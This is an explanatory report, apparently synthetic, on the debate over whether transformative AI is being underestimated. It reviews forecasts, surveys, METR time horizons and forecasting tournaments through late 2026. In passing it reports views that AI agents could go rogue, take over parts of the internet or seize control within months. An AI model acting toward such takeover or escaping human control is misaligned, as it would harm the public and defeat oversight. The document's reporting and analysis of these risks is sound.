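# Wait and see, or act early? The argument over whether transformative AI is being underestimated or overestimated

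## What are the two stances, and what exactly do they disagree about?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about how soon it will change society. Some expect it to remake economies and governments within a few years, and they complain that forecasters, journalists and officials keep underestimating it. Others expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, and complain that companies and commentators keep overselling what AI does. Governments and companies have to decide what to do before anyone knows who is right. In September 2026 the disagreement set Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI laboratory Anthropic, against President Donald Trump. Amodei asked his own industry to slow down, and Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*.

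### Definitions

Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. AGI might exist for years before it causes changes on that scale, and narrower systems might cause them without AGI.

Neither term has a settled definition, and a forecast date is of little use without one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", call electricity and the internet both transformative and normal. They also cite a much stricter definition of AGI, a single system able to do every economically valuable task, and note that automation keeps moving this target because people shift to work that machines do not yet do. Their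 example of a loose definition is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor think reveals very little about AI's effects. The newsletter writer known as Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes the same complaint about talk of "timelines" and distinguishes a system that fully automates AI research from one that can do all digital tasks.

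The wait-and-see stance is the view that strong measures should follow demonstrated harm or clear evidence, because forecasts are too weak a basis for them. The precautionary stance is the view that governments and companies should take strong measures before the evidence is clear, because the possible harm is very large or irreversible. Strong measures include bans, enforced pauses and licence requirements for developing certain models. People who disagree about bans often agree about weaker measures, such as research funding and a duty to report accidents.

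The labels "waiting" and "panic" often come from opponents, and both fit badly. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Superintelligent AI usually means AI that far outperforms the ablest humans at nearly every mental task. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) describes precaution as panic. Narayanan and Kapoor could be mistaken for advocates of waiting, but they want governments to require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, build early-warning systems, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers, all before any catastrophe. Precaution does not require panic either. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports a slowdown because the risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". It gives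 the example of rogue AI agents taking over large parts of the internet, and its case does not depend on extinction.

### Three questions in one argument

In much of the public argument, people treat three questions as one: how fast AI systems improve, how fast those systems change the economy and daily life, and what to do while both speeds are uncertain.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the essayist Richard Hanania writes that people like him, who regard AI as a normal technology, prefer to look at market indicators. He quotes a critic who points to test scores, which have risen exponentially, and takes them to imply that very powerful AI is near. The scores measure what systems can do under test conditions, while market indicators reflect what investors and customers think of those systems, so both writers could be right about their own evidence and still disagree.

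Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people. They argue that diffusion takes decades because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool, and that this would remain true however fast the methods improved. So for them, a startling test result is weak evidence of how AI will affect the economy.

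Their opponents deny this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the opposing view into three linked claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the resulting systems will quickly surpass the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Someone who accepts all three thinks superintelligence would avoid the delays that held back electricity. Someone who accepts only the earlier claims can expect astonishingly capable machines that change the world fairly little within a decade. Williams adds that each claim concerns the direction, speed and scale of change, and that the strongest sceptical arguments apply only to the speed and scale.

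What to do is a different kind of question, because the answer depends partly on values and on how much harm a mistaken policy would do. The two camps can start from the same ignorance and reach opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from. They conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The Irish Times column treats the same lack of knowledge as a reason to slow down. Better forecasts would not fully settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the burden of proof.

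Speed still matters to policy in one respect, because waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm. A Mother Jones article that gives the sceptics considerable room notes that if the shortest forecasts are right, little time is left to gather that evidence.

### How people measure progress and state forecasts

A median forecast is the middle answer of a group, or the date by which one forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not. It does not show the spread, so two people with the same median can disagree sharply about whether next year is dangerous. Zvi, for example, puts the chance that a fully automated AI researcher arrives in 2027 at under 50%, so his median is later, but he thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance.

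A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A high score can mislead people about how well a system does other work. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating tasks like drafting legal filings would change the profession far more, but that these tasks are harder to score because they have no single correct answer.

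An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025 and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

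People often misread the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent succeeds on half its attempts at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length (90 minutes to three hours) it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the people used as the benchmark to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the background that an experienced employee brings to the same job.

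OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, while other writers reserve the term for a runaway version. Whether the process runs away depends on two opposing forces that Ajeya Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better AI systems help researchers build the next ones sooner, but each further improvement takes more work to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

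### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The newest models in November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both discussed in Zvi's *AI #195*. In early December, his *AI #197* still named the OpenAI model as the latest at the frontier. AI has had its most striking successes where someone can check the answer. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams reports that others have independently verified it. He also notes that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software during the year. Results in ordinary research work are more mixed. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would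 take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring model training, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users. AI is weaker still on tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November, included tasks without a clear right answer. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. AI is also limited by its reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success inside Google only on tasks of about nine minutes, and inside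 OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes after his own upward adjustment. On METR's benchmark, a model from early 2026 reached the same rate on four-hour tasks. Part of this gap arises because an expert in the particular field may finish a METR task much faster than METR's testers, but Naam finds the gap too large for that to explain.

### A forecast does not fix a stance

A person's forecast date doesn't establish which policy they favor. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, is a common example of someone with an early date and great alarm. Mother Jones quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, but that quotation includes no policy position. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, is a better example of someone who combines an early date with a call for action. By Zvi's account, Christiano expects very rapid progress, thinks AI systems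 could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety and security are in much better shape. Amodei's position is similar. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he wants companies and then governments to agree on limits.

People hold the other combinations too, though the examples are less clear-cut for two of them. The table's rows sort people by how soon they expect large effects on society.

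| | Favours strong early action | Opposes strong early restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects large effects soon** | Paul Christiano, who calls for a pause, as Zvi reports | Donald Trump, in part: he rejects new rules, as Hindustan Times reports, but the article gives no forecast of his |
| **Expects gradual effects** | Dan Williams, in part: he doubts the speed but wants the risk to weigh heavily in decisions | Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience |

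Trump objects that rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead. Someone who expected transformative AI within two years could make the same argument more forcefully, since losing a short race to something so powerful would be worse than losing a long one. It is therefore consistent to oppose rules and expect transformative AI soon, but Trump's opposition to rules isn't evidence that he expects it.

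Narayanan and Kapoor want society to build resilience, by which they mean preparing to absorb damage, including by acting before harm occurs. They oppose keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or by banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. They expect such a policy to concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They also hedge, writing that policymakers should be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

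Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about speed, but he finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive and concludes that sceptics must allow for the possibility that the other side is right. This gives him a reason to act early without predicting that transformative AI will arrive early, though it is not a reason for any particular rule. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the industry's claims, suggest another reason to act early that doesn't depend on fast progress. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), an article published in Japanese by MIT Technology Review whose title warns readers not to fall for AI companies' hype, they argue that the year's hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from companies to their products. That alone could justify strict rules for companies, whatever the pace of progress, though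 Gebru and Bender's complaint about blame is not itself a call for such rules.

Many people also don't fit in a single row, because they spread their probability over many dates. Zvi therefore rejects both plans that assume the decisive events will come after 2027 and plans that have no fallback if they do.

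## How did predictions made before 2022 turn out?

Both sides cite old predictions. People who distrust forecasts of transformative AI point to the pioneers who promised human-level machines by the 1980s, while those who expect it soon point to the critics who listed things computers could not do, many of which computers now do.

### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell published four predictions in 1958. The best known is that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. Simon and Newell also gave computers ten years to discover and prove an important new theorem. A plausible early success came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory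 proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Simon went further in 1965, writing in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they were still far from that.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. This is the most embarrassing of the quotations but also the least reliable, since Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

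The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such promises in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In 1965 he wrote that no existing program played chess even at amateur level, though people often remember him as saying that computers would never play it well. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. His main argument was that digital computers could not manage activities in which people rely on context and a sense of what matters instead of explicit rules, such as translating ordinary language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. Programs built on hand-written rules did struggle with these tasks for decades, and in 1992 he reissued the book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Neural networks, which learn from examples, began to do both tasks well in the 2010s. Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his time, but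 his claims about computers in general were too sweeping.

### Collecting the predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* used a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The paper reported that experts' dates looked just like non-experts', which suggested that AI researchers had no special insight into timing. In a 2014 follow-up with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong and Sotala examined well-known predictions one by one, including Dreyfus's, and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident.

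In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet error. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and by her account Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Her correction did not concern the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years, but that cluster may reflect which predictions get published. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 200 years away has little reason to publish a date, so a collection of published dates will contain few distant ones.

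### What researchers have answered since 2016

A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone in a defined group. Grace has led four of them. Her team collected answers for the latest, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 the team has surveyed researchers from six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team keeps the invitation vague and pays people to respond, to limit the bias that arises when mainly worried people reply.

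The surveys' central question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is stricter than AGI. A separate question is when machines could take over every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI: every task | All occupations automatable |
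|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For 2022, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the HLMI date as 2060, while the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2059. The table omits a 2019 survey by other researchers because they changed the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

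Each HLMI date is earlier than the one before. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their dates, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers' first dates were too late. This evidence is weak because the first revision was only one year, and the largest came in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared but also after Grace's team had widened the pool of people it invited. An older survey, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had a median between 2040 and 2050. That is earlier than the date from the 2016 survey, but the older survey asked about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard.

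The gap between the table's last two columns is harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet it was 77 years later in 2016 and still 56 years later in the most recent survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the 2016 question, quoted in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, was about when machines "could be built" to do each job, not when employers would install them. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. One difference between the questions is that the one about all occupations came after a list of particular occupations, which may have led people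 to picture the hardest jobs.

Smaller changes in wording also change the answers. In a 2016 survey, researchers named 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of achieving a certain feat of image classification. When asked instead for the chance of the same feat by 2026, they again said 50%. Alexander concludes that many respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot.

The answers also covered a wide range. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median. Its own reanalysis, which pools the questions on tasks and occupations, puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A government could not plan around a single date with a range that wide, or rule out an early arrival.

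In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Concerned activists do not seem to drive these answers, since respondents in 2023 who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But researchers who see a serious risk do not all want to slow down. In 2024, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace. The results may not match opinion at the leading AI companies, whose staff now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and recommends using them as a prompt for closer study.

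### The 32 milestones

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2061, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander judged the researchers' forecasts "just right". By his count, they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, and he dated that achievement to the same year. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which was the only outcome outside their 90% confidence range.

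The even balance partly depends on how he graded two milestones, transcribing speech in many accents and building a 3D model from a video. His table for the 2016 survey marks both as achieved by 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey marks them as not yet achieved. If they hadn't been achieved, only four milestones had come early, not six. The early milestones were mostly in language and programming, such as answering open-ended factual questions and writing simple Python code. The overdue ones included laundry, telephone banking and several video games.

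The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same list of milestones, and their predictions were much less accurate. Nine milestones counted as achieved by the time of Alexander's article, all sooner than the respondents expected. Some had already been achieved when the respondents answered. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

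Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. A consistent group would have kept its dates fixed between the surveys unless it learned something new, while a group that only repeated the same delay would have moved them six years later. The median milestone moved three years later. The dates fit his suspicion, since 15 of the 32 medians in 2016 fell on 2026, exactly ten years ahead, and 16 of them in 2022 fell on 2027, exactly five years ahead. If the forecasts came largely from picking round numbers, the 2016 group's success was partly luck.

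Mathematics has since produced the largest errors on the list. The 2016 group expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a hard exam for North American undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the top student scored 90. The group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a leading mathematics journal in 2066. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award, although researchers surveyed as late as December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for such a result. Nobody had formally validated the solution when he wrote, but he adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of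 other important open problems. If even a few of these proofs hold up, the 2066 forecast was about 40 years too late.

AI's progress on the physical tasks is harder to judge. Companies have shown robots folding laundry since 2024, but the milestone requires folding as well as the best humans, and a company's own video is poor evidence of that. By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 forecast dates will have arrived, so independent judges could now grade nearly the whole list.

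### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Predictions about benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. That result depended heavily on one system, Google's Minerva, which appeared at the very end of June 2022, so their forecast would have been much closer if the deadline had been slightly earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and AI reached 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one of the other benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

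A larger set of questions gave a similarly mixed result. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts on Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023) found that forecasters did not consistently expect too much or too little progress. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. This could mean that AI improves faster on tests than in its wider effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though the analysis gives reasons for doubt. One measure of computing power tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also not very good, only narrowly beating a method that treated every outcome in the allowed range as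 equally likely.

### How little there is to score

There are fewer independent tests here than predictions. Five of the nine milestones that surprised the 2022 group came from a single product, ChatGPT, so they are closer to one surprise than five. Steinhardt's most striking result also came from a single model.

Vague wording makes the early predictions even harder to score. Minsky never said how long a generation was, or how many compartments of intellect counted as few. Precise wording makes scoring easier, but it can mean that a near miss counts as a failure. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to beat the best human StarCraft players by 2020. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players, but the forecast counts as wrong because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best.

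The best-known predictions are also a biased sample. Writers still quote Simon because he was bold, eminent and wrong, but few people have any reason to repeat a cautious forecast from 1965 that came true. The surveys largely avoid this bias because Grace recorded the answers before anyone knew the outcome, but they go back only to 2016. In that period, researchers were roughly right once and once expected much slower progress than occurred. Simon's errors are therefore a poor reason to move today's forecasts later, and the 2022 survey is only a slightly better reason to move them earlier.

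## How have forecasting tournaments and expert panels done since 2022?

The surveys of AI researchers asked mostly about dates decades away. Since 2022, forecasting tournaments and expert panels have also collected predictions about nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, and many of the outcomes are now known. Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, though they came close on several benchmarks.

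### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To compare forecasters, researchers average each person's scores over many questions.

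Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Lower scores are better, so on average she does best by announcing what she believes.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3%, and a group of experts had put it at 8.6%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on political and economic events. Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst) for a question like this, and both groups scored very poorly: the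 superforecasters got (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts got about 0.84.

However, one event is weak evidence about either group. If people give a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events and all their probabilities are right, about one event should happen, and they will score 0.95 on it. Their average over the whole set would be 0.023. People who said 8.6% each time would score better on the event that happened, but their average would be worse, at 0.027.

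### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who predict the near future well share a particular view of long-run risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

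Both groups had expected slower progress on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on the Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, while experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. With the Olympiad included, the average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Like the milestones that ChatGPT met, these results were not independent surprises.

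Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two climate questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. On these AI and climate questions, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate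 how fast technology advances.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result doesn't mean that a trend line is always the better guide.

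The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so the tournament gives little reason to trust either the alarmed or the calm participants more. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

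### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Participants in that tournament made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the coming year, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so the respondents were not a representative sample. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

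Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were fairly good:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
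| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The two near-perfect forecasts need some qualification. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents had a much better starting point than others. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, tested on five of the seven tasks, and a better model might have scored higher. On Cybench, respondents underestimated the score by 20 points. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

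Respondents were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. The organisers asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the question about weapons, where respondents had not expected models to give useful help to people with only basic training. These questions are a less direct test because the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as on the models.

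Respondents also underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Both figures are annualised, meaning what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the main reason for the miss was that revenue grew almost fivefold, when many respondents expected it to double or triple. Even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

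The respondents, who follow AI closely, underestimated customers' spending on AI but overestimated public attention to it. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. So these results don't show which group is right about when human-level machines will arrive.

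### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a more representative group in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The organisers put the same questions to members of the public.

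Panellists answer monthly surveys. For most quantities they give a median, a lower figure and an upper figure, so that the organisers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation.

The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the experts also forecast 55% by 2027. Their question covered Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark. The report calls these problems undergraduate-level, but Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Todd gives AI's scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, and plots them against forecasts on the LEAP question. His 40% matches the 40.7% in the AI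 Digest survey, whose respondents answered before Epoch added a harder fourth tier. On these figures, AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast more than four years early.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and panellists forecast scores on its hardest group. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That score is for problems released in the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of that year without naming the set of problems, so the two figures may not be comparable. A reader commenting on the Institute's article counted only 15 hard problems, of which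 GPT-5.2 had solved five. On a set of that size, eight solved problems would give 53%. The same reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but on so small a set, solving four more problems than the best earlier models raises the score by 27 percentage points.

**Time horizons.** In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at three hours and six minutes. Most of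 the growth that the experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed. In the same survey, superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd ranks superforecasters among the least accurate groups on recent AI progress. His own forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and he thinks this may be too high.

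Early results of this kind are biased towards showing underestimation, because a forecast for the end of 2030 can prove too low at any time before then but can't prove too high until the deadline. In the first surveys, the experts also expected AI to use 7% of American electricity and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030. If those forecasts turn out to be too high, the error will not show for years. The forecasts for the end of 2025 are a fairer test because they could fail in either direction. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to be done with AI's help at that point and the outcome was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than on the benchmarks.

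### How far the panel has changed its mind

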